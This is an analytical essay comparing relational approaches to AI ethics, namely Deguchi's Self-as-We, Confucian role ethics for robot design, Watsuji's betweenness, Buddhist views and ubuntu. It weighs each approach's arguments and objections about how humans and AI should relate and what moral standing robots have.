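# Yasuo Deguchi's Self-as-We and other relational approaches to AI ethics from Asia and Africa

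## Deguchi's argument that no one acts alone, and the place it gives AI

Relational ethics is any ethics that starts from relationships rather than from separate individuals or their inner properties. Confucian and Buddhist thinkers in Asia have developed versions of it, as have thinkers in the ubuntu tradition of southern Africa. They oppose the view that a person is a self-sufficient unit who thinks, decides and acts independently, and that human dignity and freedom rest on the ability to do so. On that view, people are already complete individuals before they enter into relationships. The difference matters for AI because individualists mostly ask whether a machine has inner properties such as consciousness, while relational thinkers ask how people and machines relate to each other.

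Yasuo Deguchi, a professor of philosophy at Kyoto University, starts from what people are unable to do. His thesis, Self-as-We, is that the self is a "WE" of people, artefacts and natural things, of which the "I" is one member. In *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life* (2018), Deguchi presented this as a thought experiment that would revive an East Asian "holistic self". He traced that self in part to the Buddhist idea of a "true self", which had occupied Kitarō Nishida and other Kyoto School philosophers. In *The WE-turn of Action* (2025), he turned the thought experiment into a chain of arguments. "WE-turn" is his name for moving action, selfhood, rights, responsibility and other values from the "I" to the "WE".

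Deguchi worked out what follows for AI in a slide lecture, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between Humans and AI"), at the fifth meeting of the Study Group on the Relationship Between People and Digital Technologies for a Future Society, run by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The slides are undated, but he presumably spoke on 4 August 2026, the date on the ministry's summary of the fourth meeting, which was a companion paper for the same session. In March 2026 the ministry expected the group, among other things, to draw a line between what people may leave to technology and what they should do themselves.

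### What no one can do

Deguchi calls an incapability "fundamental" if every human has it and no amount of effort removes it. Nobody can live for ever, for example. His system rests on two others:

- No individual can perform a bodily action alone.
- No individual can fully control the others whose help the action needs.

Deguchi's argument about action uses only the inability to act alone. He uses the inability to control others in a separate account of how people come to experience themselves as part of a WE. In the ministry slides he extends both claims from humans to every agent, including robots and AI. He concedes that the claims are too basic to prove from anything deeper, so he can only illustrate them.

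Deguchi argues that even riding a bicycle, which looks like something a person does alone, depends on many contributors and would fail if any one of them were missing. The rider has to ride properly, the tyres and chain have to hold, and other people have to maintain the roads and signals. People had to invent and improve the bicycle, many of them now dead, and factories and shops have to make and sell bicycles. The rider also needs oxygen, air pressure and gravity. Some of these contributors mean to support cycling, but most do not, and Deguchi allows that some may even want to hinder it.

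They also have to work in step with one another, so he calls the whole a "multi-agent system". By this he means everything necessary for a given action, including both what acts on purpose and what is only a cause. He is not referring to teams of AI programs.

Hardly anyone would dispute the facts in this example. The dispute is over whether they tell us anything about who is riding.

### From "I do it" to "we do it"

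Deguchi gets from the bicycle to his conclusion with three premises:

1. No one can perform a bodily action alone.
2. The doer of an action is whatever is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. The doer need not be conscious of doing it.

The rider is necessary for the ride but not sufficient. The whole multi-agent system is necessary and sufficient, since the ride happens when the system is in place and fails when it isn't. So the system is the doer, even though it has no mind. "I ride" becomes "we ride", and the same applies to every bodily action.

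Deguchi's argument depends mostly on the claim that a doer must be necessary and sufficient for the action, which he supports with the example of sumo. One wrestler can't hold a bout alone, and two wrestlers and a spectator are more than it needs, so the doer is the pair, who are necessary and together sufficient. The example is plausible only because he leaves out the air, the gravity and the ground, which a bout needs as much as a bicycle ride does. If these count, the pair is not sufficient and so is not the doer. If they don't count because they don't wrestle, then they don't count in a bicycle ride either, because they don't ride, and the rider is the doer after all. Deguchi has to exclude such conditions to make his premise plausible, but include them to conclude that no one acts alone.

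The argument also has a logical gap. Suppose two bridges cross a river and the rider could use either. Neither bridge is necessary, so neither belongs to the system, but the rider can't cross without one. All the necessary things together are therefore not enough for the ride. Deguchi could reply that the action is this particular ride over this particular bridge. That closes the gap, but it also makes almost every detail of the ride necessary, so being necessary no longer means very much.

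Oxygen isn't a co-actor in the ordinary sense of the word, and Deguchi doesn't quite insist that it is. He professes a "metaphysical minimalism", taking no position on whether agents or the WE really exist as things in their own right, and offers the WE as a "guideline" for living. He also grants that the rider has the central role, and that the members are equal only in being indispensable. On this reading, the WE-turn is a proposal to describe action in a way that keeps people's dependence in view. The proposal seems reasonable, but it doesn't refute someone who says "I ride, and I need air to do it", since that person acknowledges the same dependence while still speaking of a single actor.

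Deguchi's model for a doer that is not conscious is the "man-computer symbiosis" that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider described in 1960. Licklider expected a partnership of people and computers to think in ways no human brain ever had, without supposing that the partnership had a mind of its own. Allowing mindless doers raises a different worry. If any mindless system could act, a typhoon would be a doer, its storm would be an action, and "action" would mean no more than causing something. Deguchi therefore counts a mindless system as a doer only if it necessarily includes a conscious being, and humans in particular.

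In 2025, a critic took a more radical position and objected to the requirement that the WE include a human. The critic compared Deguchi's theory with theories that count everything that does anything as an actor, and argued that his explains more from the human point of view but less in general. For example, when animals eat a tree's fruit and drop the seeds elsewhere, we can correctly say that the tree gets offspring and the animals get food without mentioning a human. In the critic's view, making a deliberating mind indispensable would bring back the human centre that the WE was meant to remove. The critic also wanted Deguchi to consider the "I" over time, since a falconer's quick decision draws on years of practice with hawks.

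Deguchi's texts contain a reasonable answer to the critic. He already said in 2025 that artificial beings might fill the conscious role, and his slides require only that one member, whoever it is, be able to be aware of taking part. The slides also include the time dimension that the critic missed. In them, Deguchi pictures a human life as a tube whose contents change as members come and go, with the person's own line always inside it. A guideline for how people should live can hardly avoid a human perspective. The critic's point is stronger if someone reads the WE-turn as a general theory of what acts in the world.

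### The self as a WE

Deguchi moves from action to selfhood by adopting a view he finds in cognitive science, that the self is the doer of bodily action. If the doer is a WE, the self is a WE too. He writes this as I ∈ WE = Self, where ∈ means "is a member of", and contrasts it with a position he ascribes to Hegel, I = WE = Self, in which nothing distinguishes the individual from the community. In Deguchi's formula, the "I" is only a member of the WE, so it is neither the whole self nor absorbed into it.

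Deguchi calls a system with no "I" in it a "THEY". The reason is partly grammatical, since "we" is a first-person word and there must be somebody to whom it applies. A WE therefore needs an "I", just as the "I" needs a WE to do anything.

Deguchi traces the ordinary sense of acting alone to pain. He argues that pain evolved as an alarm that makes an animal flee, and that to work it must present the body as one thing, sharply separated from its surroundings. This gives rise to a "natural illusion" of a single, separate "I". The WE behind any action has a boundary too, but he thinks nobody can say exactly where it runs. That is in tension with his remark that it is "simple" to determine who belongs. The test is simple to state but hard to apply to everyone who ever contributed to the bicycle.

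Deguchi also treats thinking and deciding as bodily actions, because both need bodily processes. Descartes' *cogito*, "I think", becomes *cogitamus*, "we think". Deguchi counts language and other people's opinions as fellow members of the thinker, which goes further than the influence most people would accept they have. The "I" differs from the other members only in always being aware, in real time, of taking part.

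### Human unemployment

Besides their jobs, people may lose their self-esteem, irreplaceability and reason for existing once humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. Deguchi calls this further loss "human unemployment". The danger depends on a tradition he calls "capabilism" and traces back to Aristotle, in which human worth comes from intellectual ability. Being slower than cars and aeroplanes has not shaken people's sense of worth. Being less intelligent than AI could, because so much philosophy has based human worth on intellect, and any worth that depends on being the most able can be lost to a more able machine.

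Deguchi's remedy is to base self-worth on inability. Since nobody can act alone, everybody who acts belongs to a WE, and that WE needs its "I" to be a WE. This remains true however clever machines become, so he describes the resulting self-esteem as immune to the singularity, by which he means AI surpassing human intellect. He treats incapability as a merit because it opens a person to others, whereas a being that could act alone would have no WE to belong to. He says the idea descends from the East Asian "holy fool", a figure whose lack of cleverness is a form of wisdom.

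Deguchi's inference from incapability to irreplaceability is weak. The "I" being unable to act alone shows that it needs the others, not that they need it. The bicycle needs its rider to steer and pedal, which are things the rider *can* do. Being necessary also doesn't make something irreplaceable. A bicycle needs a chain, which a shop can replace in ten minutes. Deguchi can answer that a different rider would make a different WE, so each "I" is irreplaceable in its own WE, but the same reasoning would make each chain irreplaceable too.

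Deguchi could instead say that the "I" is special because it alone is always aware of taking part, which would set people apart from chains. But awareness is a capability, so human worth would again depend on something humans can do and machines, perhaps, cannot yet do. It would also leave out a person in a coma, who performs no action in Deguchi's sense, although he says that every human is irreplaceable under all circumstances.

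Machines can also act without people. Suppose that an automated laboratory designs, runs and interprets its own experiments. Deguchi would have to call it a THEY, or else find its "I" somewhere. The engineers who built it are necessary members, just as the bicycle's inventors are, but they may be asleep or dead and unaware of what it is doing. If it is a THEY, it has no "I", and the argument gives no reason to think that humans matter to it. A scientist whom the laboratory has displaced is still an indispensable member of the WE that makes her breakfast. That may be some comfort, but she has lost a different way of being needed. The argument from incapability doesn't show whether anyone will need her work, though Deguchi does separate human unemployment from the loss of jobs, and he argues separately that humans and AI must cancel out each other's biases in intellectual work.

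### AI as a fellow member

Deguchi judges whether a WE is good or bad largely by what is at its centre. In a "centre-occupied" WE, one member or group puts its own interests and values at the centre and makes everyone else serve them. His examples are dictatorship, social inequality and a bad kind of anthropocentrism, in which the human species takes the centre for itself. The usual view of AI, with humans as masters and AI as their slave, also fits this description. He takes the terms "master" and "slave" from Aristotle, who put slaves and tools on the same level. For Deguchi, an AI that treated humans as its slaves would make the WE equally bad.

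The good alternative is an "empty-centred" WE, whose members deliberately leave the centre vacant. Its members are not equal in every respect. Deguchi thinks it would be unethical to treat a stone and a human alike, and he places humans near the centre, though never in it. They are there because they have moral awareness and will, not because they are human. An AI that acquired both would also be near the centre.

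Deguchi's "fellowship model" applies this argument to AI. Humans and AI are fellow members of a WE, and neither serves the other one-sidedly. Developers have to build AI that refuses to help a user set up a dictatorship or entrench inequality. Deguchi also wants AI to strengthen a person's ties to the rest of the WE, for example by suggesting that the user ask another person directly, rather than keeping the user in conversation only with itself. He gives artefacts some minimal rights too.

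For present systems, this may not be very far from using AI decently as a tool. Deguchi says that current AI has no moral awareness, will, pain or emotions, and is a "passive agent" whose only duty is to let others use it to improve the WE. It is hard to see how a relationship of interests could be two-way with something that has no interests. The model does change the purposes for which people may use AI today, and it already provides an answer for when an AI does have interests.

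Deguchi distinguishes always having a final say in a decision from being the only one who decides, which he thinks people usually confuse. In his view, every decision is joint, but most members of the WE are absent when it becomes final. The "I" is always present, though others may be too, so it has a permanent final say but no monopoly. In the slides, he redefines autonomy along these lines. He sees nothing wrong with talking a decision over with an AI and making the final decision together, as people have always done with family and colleagues. But if the AI has brainwashed, controlled or addicted the person, he considers the joint decision a sham that violates the person's final say.

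The idea that the "I" has the final say is probably the most usable part of Deguchi's view, but it doesn't follow from his metaphysical claim that no one can act alone. In 2025 he presented the final say as a fact about how decisions work. In the slides he adds that the "I" *ought* to have it, at least where the matter bears urgently on its own body. He needs this addition because if the final say were simply a fact, no AI could violate it. But someone could accept that all decisions are joint and still hold that the best-informed member should have the final say.

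Another critic argued in 2025 that if the WE comes before the "I", the "I" is subordinate to it, and a "totalitarian" WE becomes hard to avoid. Deguchi himself had used that phrase for groups that are hostile to outsiders and press their own members to conform. His remedy was a moral duty, binding on every member, to make the WE better. The critic replied that this duty could itself become totalitarian and that it would bind victims too. A woman whose husband beats her, for example, would share the duty to improve the WE she forms with him.

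Deguchi can answer part of this. The "I" is a member that the WE never absorbs and that keeps its final say, and a WE with an empty centre has no place for a ruler. In the slides he also grades duties, so that members with moral awareness owe more than stones or bicycles do. But he grades duties by capacity, not by who did the wrong, which leaves the wife and the husband with the same level of duty. His proposal for preventing abuses adds to the problem. When a member is about to violate another's rights, Deguchi wants the others to calm that member through "mutual grooming", which for humans includes kind words, shared meals and embraces. He regards coercive power as an evil, but a necessary one where grooming fails or was never possible. That exception gives the wife a way out, but he would still have to add that she has no duty to soothe her attacker first.

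## Confucian roles and Watsuji's betweenness applied to robots

Deguchi gives every member of a WE the same basic duty, to make the WE better. The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read Confucianism as a role ethics, in which duties come from roles such as parent, teacher or friend, so two people in one relationship can owe each other different things. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines have based a programme for designing robots on this reading. The Japanese philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō (1889–1960) also began from relationships, but was mainly interested in how a person can belong to a group and still stand apart from it. Few people have applied his work to machines.

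### Persons as the sum of their roles

In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), Zhu, Williams and colleagues quote Rosemont and Ames's definition of a person as "the totality of roles" she lives "in relation to specific others". On this view, there is no separate, truer person beneath her roles as someone's daughter, teacher and neighbour. Each role is both a fact and a standard. Having a child makes a man a father, but he can be a better or worse one.

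Confucians call the demand to live up to a role the "rectification of names". In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a duke asks about government, and Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. The second use of each word refers to a standard for the role, so a father who neglects his children falls short of the name.

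People learn their roles largely through *li*, or ritual, which covers everyday greetings as well as funerals and sacrifices. In *Confucian robot ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) describe this learning as a cycle of observing how others behave, reflecting on whether they behave properly, and then trying the behaviour oneself. Ritual gives visible form to virtues such as *ren* (benevolence or humaneness), so other people can judge how well someone has grasped them. Zhu and colleagues add that a father learns to be a good father from dealing with his daughter rather than from books. The attitude behind a ritual matters more than the outward performance. This makes it harder to include robots, since a robot can easily say "good morning" but may not have the attitude behind the greeting.

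### Giving a robot a role

Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen took up role ethics partly because robots can influence people's morals by accident. In their group's earlier experiments, when a robot responded to an order to destroy a computer by asking which computer was meant, its question made the destruction seem more acceptable. They concluded that a robot must be able to object to such orders, and that its role should shape how it objects.

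Most designers of "moral" robots had tried to program general rules. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, proposed that a robot should also represent the relationships around it, its own role in each, and which actions are benevolent in that role. Early Confucians recognised five central relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Only friendship clearly suits a robot, so the researchers suggested a new set of five:

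- owner and "ownee", such as an elderly person and a personal service robot
- supervisor and subordinate, such as an employee and a cleaning robot
- adept and novice, such as a robot tutor and a child
- teammates, such as a robot and an astronaut doing repairs
- friends, such as a robot companion and a child in hospital

They write a role-based norm as R ∧ C ⇒ A, where R is a set of people in their roles, C is the conditions, and A is the action that suits them. For example, if X is a police officer and Y is a driver (R), and X is on duty and Y is speeding (C), then X can give Y a ticket (A). Each part of the formula has a lower and an upper probability, because a robot may be unsure who has which role.

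Williams and colleagues noticed that this first version isn't very Confucian, because "police officer" is a label on one individual, whereas a Confucian role always relates one person to another. They therefore suggested storing roles in pairs. If X teaches a course and Y is enrolled in it, the robot infers that X is Y's teacher and Y is X's student. X can then be a teacher to Y and a friend to Z, with different duties to each.

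The pairs still don't settle which actions are benevolent. The researchers let designers fill that gap by calculating benefits or using fixed rules, which means that much of the robot's moral reasoning still relies on the theories they wanted to get away from. The roles do make the question narrower and easier, because the robot has to work out what a tutor should do for this pupil rather than what anyone should do for anyone.

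Roles can also shape what the robot says. A robot asked to fetch a wallet left on a desk could answer that this would be stealing, which is wrong. It could also answer that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean, and that a good friend wouldn't take it.

The Colorado researchers want a robot to help people become better as well as behave well itself, and they draw on three principles by the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. If it has other options, it should avoid doing to people what they would most dislike. It must also help people pursue moral improvement, unless that conflicts with the first two principles, and must refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone could program these principles directly, because such laws are too ambiguous and too hard to compute, but they think designers can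 use them to judge a finished robot.

Zhu and colleagues model moral help on Confucian friendship, in which good friends are demanding and tell each other when they are going wrong. They argue that a robot should likewise sometimes rebuke a person, even if this is impolite, and preferably before the person has acted. The rebuke is meant to awaken what the Confucian thinker Mencius called the "heart of shame". Over time, the person should learn to examine her own conduct and depend less on the robot.

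When a robot criticises someone, it may be applying a company's idea of a better person, whereas a friend's criticism is the friend's own. Williams and colleagues recognise that people could resent the robot's criticism for that reason. Confucian friends also correct each other. If only the robot does the correcting, the relationship looks more like that of a teacher and a pupil, though the person may never have asked to be taught.

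### Rites instead of rights

Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, two American business ethicists, apply Confucian ideas to how people should treat robots. Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* reports Kim's view that people can respect robots without giving them rights. He would instead make them "rites bearers", with role obligations in activities they share with people. Kim and Strudler think rights tend to set their holders against each other, so robot rights would invite conflict between humans and machines, while rites give each participant a part in a shared activity. They argue that people should treat robots respectfully because people make robots in their own image, and so degrade themselves by treating them badly.

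That answer works for present robots because it doesn't require them to feel anything. It bases respect for robots on the effect on people, so it doesn't give robots moral standing, which would mean that their treatment matters for their own sake. If robots ever had interests of their own, rites alone would protect them poorly. Rights matter most when a relationship has broken down, and a servant who has an honoured place at the ceremony but no claim against the master has little protection once the master stops honouring that place.

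### Can a robot's role be just, and can it be real?

The main objection to role ethics is that roles can entrench hierarchy. Traditional Confucian societies ranked fathers above sons and husbands above wives. Williams and colleagues would have robots recognise "spouse and spouse" instead of "husband and wife", to avoid the patriarchal associations. But they also count the ranking of roles as a reason Confucianism suits robots, and "owner and ownee" is an extremely unequal relationship. Liu's order of priority makes the problem worse because it puts the assigned role first, so a robot guard in an unjust prison would fulfil its role by keeping people locked up.

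Confucians reply that the duty to object is part of the subordinate's role. In the *Classic of Family Reverence*, which Rosemont and Ames translated, Confucius scorns the idea that a good son obeys his father's every command, and says a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong. Mencius went further when asked about the killing of a tyrant. He said he had heard of the killing of a mere fellow, not of a ruler, because the tyrant no longer deserved to be called one. People can therefore use the rectification of names to judge their superiors as well as their subordinates.

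Confucian roles allow a minister to correct the ruler, which is a good answer to the charge of blind obedience. It is a weaker answer to the charge of inequality, because the minister still ranks below the ruler. It is also unclear how much of this applies to robots. Zhu and colleagues accept that a son's rebuke of his father may be neither effective nor encouraged, given the difference in power. They model social robots on friends, but a household robot that its owner can switch off seems closer to the son.

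Another objection is that a robot only simulates its role. In *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro 2013), the philosopher Rafael Capurro tells the information ethicist Makoto Nakada that programmers can fix some human rules in a machine and call the result a robot morality, but the machine is still a "what" and not a "who". In his view, it shares no world with others and has no self to lose or gain in dealing with them. Confucius would presumably have had some sympathy with this objection, since he distrusted "a clever tongue and fine appearance". Under the design programme, a robot could talk about being a good friend without representing friendship anywhere in its reasoning. Current language models will play almost any role that a user describes, so a convincing performance is little evidence that a robot does more than simulate its role.

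Confucians reply that people become persons by living their roles well, and that nobody starts out as one. Zhu and colleagues quote the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong as saying that robots could qualify too, if they take on ethically relevant roles and duties. Gunkel (2020), in *Shifting Perspectives*, welcomes the change of focus because most robot ethicists get stuck on what qualifies an individual as a moral agent. But Wong also says that personhood depends on one's attitude to the virtues, and Capurro disputes that robots have any attitudes. Zhu and colleagues note that people often perceive robots as agents, but this perception doesn't show that robots are agents.

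As a safer fallback, Zhu and colleagues also consider treating the robot as a technology like any other, which Confucians would judge by whether it improves people's lives and relationships. By that standard, a robot tutor that gets a child to reflect on cheating has done its job, whether or not it cares about the child. But the robot then no longer occupies a role in the full sense. It is closer to the vessels in a ritual, which help people perform the ritual well but don't take part in it.

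### Watsuji's betweenness

Watsuji set out his theory in *Rinrigaku* ("Ethics"), published in three volumes between 1937 and 1949. He starts from *ningen*, the Japanese word for a human being, whose two characters mean "person" and "between". He takes this as a clue that a human being is both an individual and a member of society, and that neither comes first. *Aidagara*, or betweenness, is his word for the relations between people without which no one is a person. He points out that even a philosopher sitting alone and doubting that other people exist writes the doubt down in a shared language for others to read. His theory is partly Confucian, in that he explains the *rin* in *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, through the same five relationships that the Colorado researchers adapted for robots.

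What he adds is an account of how people break with their groups. He describes it as a double negation:

1. A person becomes an individual by negating the group, for example by refusing what it expects of her.
2. She then negates her separateness and returns, and the group exists only because its members keep doing this.

Watsuji thinks ethical life requires people to break away from their group, since otherwise they have no individuality to give up, and then to return, since staying away cuts them off from what made them persons. For example, a daughter who refuses to take over the family shop and moves away becomes someone in her own right, and not just the next shopkeeper. If she later takes up her place in the family again, she does so as someone who could have stayed away. Watsuji's view draws on the Buddhist idea of emptiness, that nothing exists independently, so neither the individual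 nor the group has a fixed nature of its own.

Critics object that Watsuji doesn't treat the two movements as equal, because he locates goodness in the return. He also ranked communities from the family up to the state, which he treated as the ethical organisation that contains all the others. During the war he wrote in praise of loyalty to the emperor. On this view, someone who resists the state is only going through a stage before returning to it.

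Watsuji's defenders reply that emptiness applies to the state as much as to the individual, so no state can claim to be absolute. A group that stopped its members from breaking away would also destroy the process that sustains it, and a person need not return to the same group on the same terms. Watsuji revised his account of the state after the war. This defence shows that someone can accept double negation without accepting his politics. But the criticism still applies to the original book, which gives very little protection to a person who has good reason never to return.

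Watsuji did not write about AI, so any application of his ideas to robots extends them. The British scholar Andrew McStay draws on him and other modern Japanese philosophers to bring ideas of community and sincerity into the ethics of "emotional AI" (systems that infer and respond to people's feelings). *Bungen* (2024) reinterprets aidagara (betweenness) to explain how cultures interact. Nakada and Capurro discuss robots in terms of *ba*, a shared place in which people and things appear to one another. This is close to Watsuji's theme, but they don't use his theory.

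One could extend aidagara to robots by asking how a machine changes the relations between people. When a care robot lifts a patient, a nurse may have more time for the patient or may stop coming into the room. This use of the concept stays fairly close to Watsuji, who discussed roads and the post as ways of connecting people. Treating the robot as a party to the relationship goes much further. The robot would have to be able to break with the group and come back, which most designers are trying to prevent. A robot that refuses to fetch a stolen wallet breaks with the group in a small way, but only if the refusal is in some sense its own.

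### Where Deguchi differs

Confucius and Watsuji are concerned with relations between persons. Objects matter to them as ritual vessels, houses or roads, so anyone who wants to include a robot in these relations has to argue that it is enough like a person. Deguchi needs no such argument, since his WE includes artefacts and AI from the start. A bicycle chain is a member without simulating anything, so the simulation objection doesn't count against an AI's membership. But because membership is this broad, we learn little from it about AI in particular, and Deguchi has to appeal to abilities such as moral awareness to distinguish a robot tutor from a desk.

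The source of duties differs as well. If a pupil asks a robot tutor for the exam answers, a role ethicist can quickly say that a good tutor wouldn't hand them over. Deguchi's tutor, or its developers, would have to ask whether handing them over makes the WE better, which is a much vaguer question. Roles are less helpful when nobody has settled what a role involves, as with AI companions, or when the role itself is bad. Deguchi has the advantage there, because his fellowship model lets him reject the pair of owner and ownee outright, while a role ethicist has to find grounds for reform within the role. Watsuji is between the two, since he has duties arise in particular relationships that all belong to the same movement of leaving and returning.

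Deguchi also starts from a human limit, while Confucians start from something people achieve. In the Confucian view, becoming a person takes effort, and people can fail at it. Nobody earns or loses a place in Deguchi's WE by how well they do, because nobody can act alone. This makes his view more generous to people who can achieve little, although a Confucian can reply that a newborn already has a role as somebody's child. It also gives him less to say about how people get better at living with others, which is the purpose of ritual and practice. People have to carry out Watsuji's double negation, but it isn't quite an achievement or a limit.

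They also have to be able to leave, a point on which Deguchi differs from Watsuji. Deguchi writes that the WE is not a costume that the "I" can take off. He describes the "I" in four layers: a bodily system, the subject of a momentary experience such as pain, the awareness that continues from one experience to the next, and the leading character of a life story. Two philosophers who compared him with Kitarō Nishida, the founder of the Kyoto School, argued in 2025 that none of these layers can really oppose the whole. Nishida and Watsuji saw that opposition as the source of ethics.

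The same comparison shows how little Deguchi assumes. Nishida held that reality itself is contradictory. For him, the world is both one and many, and a carpenter both shapes the wood and is shaped by it. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted most of his system, including a self that is inseparable from the world, but it is hard to know how to test the claim. Deguchi starts from the modest premise that no one can act alone, which readers can check against the example of riding a bicycle, and adds further premises only as he needs them. He doesn't say whether reality is contradictory. But he has interpreted Nishida using dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, so his silence is a choice of method and not a rejection of the idea.

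The two philosophers thought that assuming so little causes Deguchi difficulty when he turns to values. Someone could agree that a WE rides the bicycle and still hold the rider alone responsible for running a red light. Nishida can explain where obligation comes from, because he thinks I become an "I" only by recognising another person as a "thou". Deguchi can note that people with conflicting values belong to one WE, but this doesn't show what they owe each other or that they need each other's opposition. Still, his modest premise is probably the better place to start with engineers and officials, who are unlikely to accept that reality is contradictory before they discuss robots, though he then has to argue for the duties separately.

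## What robots are owed in Buddhist ethics, ubuntu and Deguchi's WE

Deguchi grants present-day robots a right even though he thinks they feel nothing. This would puzzle most Buddhists, who first ask whether a being can suffer, and most followers of ubuntu, who ask what relationships it can have. All three agree that nobody exists alone, but that belief does little to determine what people owe a robot.

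### Buddhist ethics without a self

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, set out a Buddhist approach to AI in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020). He relies on the teachings of non-self (no fixed, independent self exists) and interdependence (everything depends on other things).

An old Buddhist text, the *Questions of King Milinda*, illustrates non-self with a chariot. The monk Nāgasena asks the king whether the chariot is its axle, its wheels or its frame, and the king says no each time. "Chariot" is only a convenient name for the assembled parts. In the same way, "Nāgasena" is a name for a changing bundle of bodily and mental processes, with no separate self that has them.

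In The Good Robot's interview *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), Hongladarom says that people become compassionate by seeing a world of connected things rather than a world of egos. Connection alone wouldn't make them compassionate, since a parasite is connected to its host. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva gave a better argument, that if suffering has no owner, nobody has a reason to relieve only their own. Critics reply that it is then unclear who is better off when the suffering stops.

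Reducing suffering is also Hongladarom's test for a technology. He wrote in 2021 that people should use facial recognition only if they can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being, and that everyone counts, not just the users. The test is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

Hongladarom calls the ideal "machine enlightenment", but he means it as a metaphor. He told The Good Robot that it would be absurd to say machines can become enlightened, and he saw no prospect of a conscious machine any time soon. His ideal machine is excellent both technically and ethically. A face-recognition camera that keeps mistaking one person for another fails technically, and even a camera that works perfectly fails ethically if it serves a government persecuting a minority. Buddhists follow rules of conduct that lead towards an enlightenment they may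 never reach in this life, and he wants guidelines for machines to work the same way.

Hongladarom accepts that a Buddhist code for AI would look much like the European ones, covering privacy, transparency and accountability. He would put more weight on including marginalised groups and reducing inequality. Buddhists also train themselves to catch a bad thought before acting on it, though it is much less clear how a company would do this.

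### Could a robot be the one who suffers?

Hongladarom's test mostly concerns what machines do to people, but Shigeki Moro, a Buddhist scholar at Hanazono University in Kyoto, asks how people may treat machines. In *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-nature and Ethics", 2020), Moro explains that Buddhists regard harming any sentient being, human or not, as wrong. One Buddhist school treats consciousness as the mark of life, and Moro thinks nobody can rule out a computer acquiring a stream of consciousness. If one did, harming it would be wrong in the same way as harming an animal.

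The roboticist Masahiro Mori goes much further and holds that robots already have Buddha-nature, which many East Asian Buddhists attribute to every sentient being. Mori's Zen teacher told him that robots are already awakened and only humans are deluded. Moro objects that Mori says the same about everything, so his respect for robots is hard to distinguish from respect for stones. This respect is also meant to improve the human who shows it. Like Tae Wan Kim's rites, it gives people a reason to treat robots well without giving robots a claim to that treatment.

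Mori admires robots because they lack craving, but James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, takes this lack to mean that they aren't sentient at all. Buddhistdoor's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* reports his argument that self-awareness comes only with the illusion of a self and a craving for it. If Hughes is right, engineers would have to build in craving, the cause of suffering, to make a robot that people could wrong. Hongladarom's test would then give them a strong reason not to build it.

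### Dissolving the self or enlarging it

The example of the chariot in Nāgasena's dialogue with King Milinda closely resembles Deguchi's example of the bicycle. Nāgasena lists the chariot's parts to show that there is no chariot over and above them, and likewise no Nāgasena over and above his own parts. Deguchi lists everything needed to ride a bicycle and concludes that all of it together is the self. Both agree that the separate "I" is an illusion, but Deguchi keeps the "I" as an essential member of "a larger self", while most Buddhists would stop looking for a self at all.

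A Buddhist could fairly object that people cling to what is "ours" as greedily as to what is "mine". Nationalists often do. Deguchi intends the WE's empty centre to prevent this, but he still wants each person to draw self-esteem from being irreplaceable. Many Buddhists would treat the wish to be irreplaceable as part of the problem. In Deguchi's example, a scientist outperformed by a machine learns that the WE still needs her. A Buddhist would instead teach her not to mind whether she is needed.

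Deguchi's approach is probably easier to live with, since few people can stop wanting to matter, but the Buddhist approach is less open to counterexamples because it doesn't have to show that anyone is irreplaceable.

### Ubuntu and the community of persons

Ubuntu thinkers also reject the idea that individuals are self-sufficient, but they keep persons at the centre. They often quote a Zulu saying that means roughly that a person is a person through other persons. In 2020, the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi used this idea to criticise the use of rationality as the test for personhood. He argued that the builders of AI had inherited this test from Western philosophy, and that colonisers had used it to deny full personhood to people they judged less rational. Under this test, a machine that reasons well could be considered for personhood while its owners continue to exploit the people whose data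 they collected.

Mhlambi and Deguchi both refuse to base human worth on intellect. Deguchi worries that machines will soon surpass everyone intellectually, while Mhlambi is concerned with people whom others have ranked too low for centuries, and with AI systems that continue this ranking when used to decide who gets a loan or a job.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, has turned ubuntu into a more exact theory. He holds that right action honours communal relationships, or communion. In these relationships, people identify with each other, thinking of themselves as "we" and working on shared projects, and they show solidarity by helping each other out of sympathy. A being has full moral standing if it can both commune with others and be an object of communion, and partial standing if it can only be an object. A dog, for example, may not be able to commune as people do,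 but people can include it in their lives and act for its good.

A present-day robot has a weak claim to moral status under Metz's theory. People can work on projects with it, and may say "we" when they do, but solidarity requires that something be good or bad for the robot itself. Charging its battery benefits whoever uses it, not the robot. If a future robot had a welfare, the theory would give it at least as much moral status as a dog.

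Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei (2022) are more welcoming to robots. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, they discuss Klara, a sick girl's robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. They argue that an ubuntu ethic gives Klara moral standing because of her relationships and her "pro-social virtues", such as her devotion to the girl. They also discuss Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* who has inner qualities such as sentience and rationality. An individualist would look for these qualities when judging whether Adam has moral standing, but for an ubuntu thinker they don't settle the question.

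A critic responded that robots as advanced as these would deserve moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. The critic also questioned Jecker and colleagues' view that, all else being equal, people should save a human before such a robot. That priority is hard to defend if relationships and virtues are what count, since Klara may have more of both than many humans. Deguchi would reject the priority as bad anthropocentrism if being human were the only reason for it.

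Relying on novels creates a further difficulty. Ishiguro tells the story from Klara's point of view, so his readers know that she has an inner life. A company could build a robot that acts just as devoted but has no inner life, and its customers might not be able to tell the difference.

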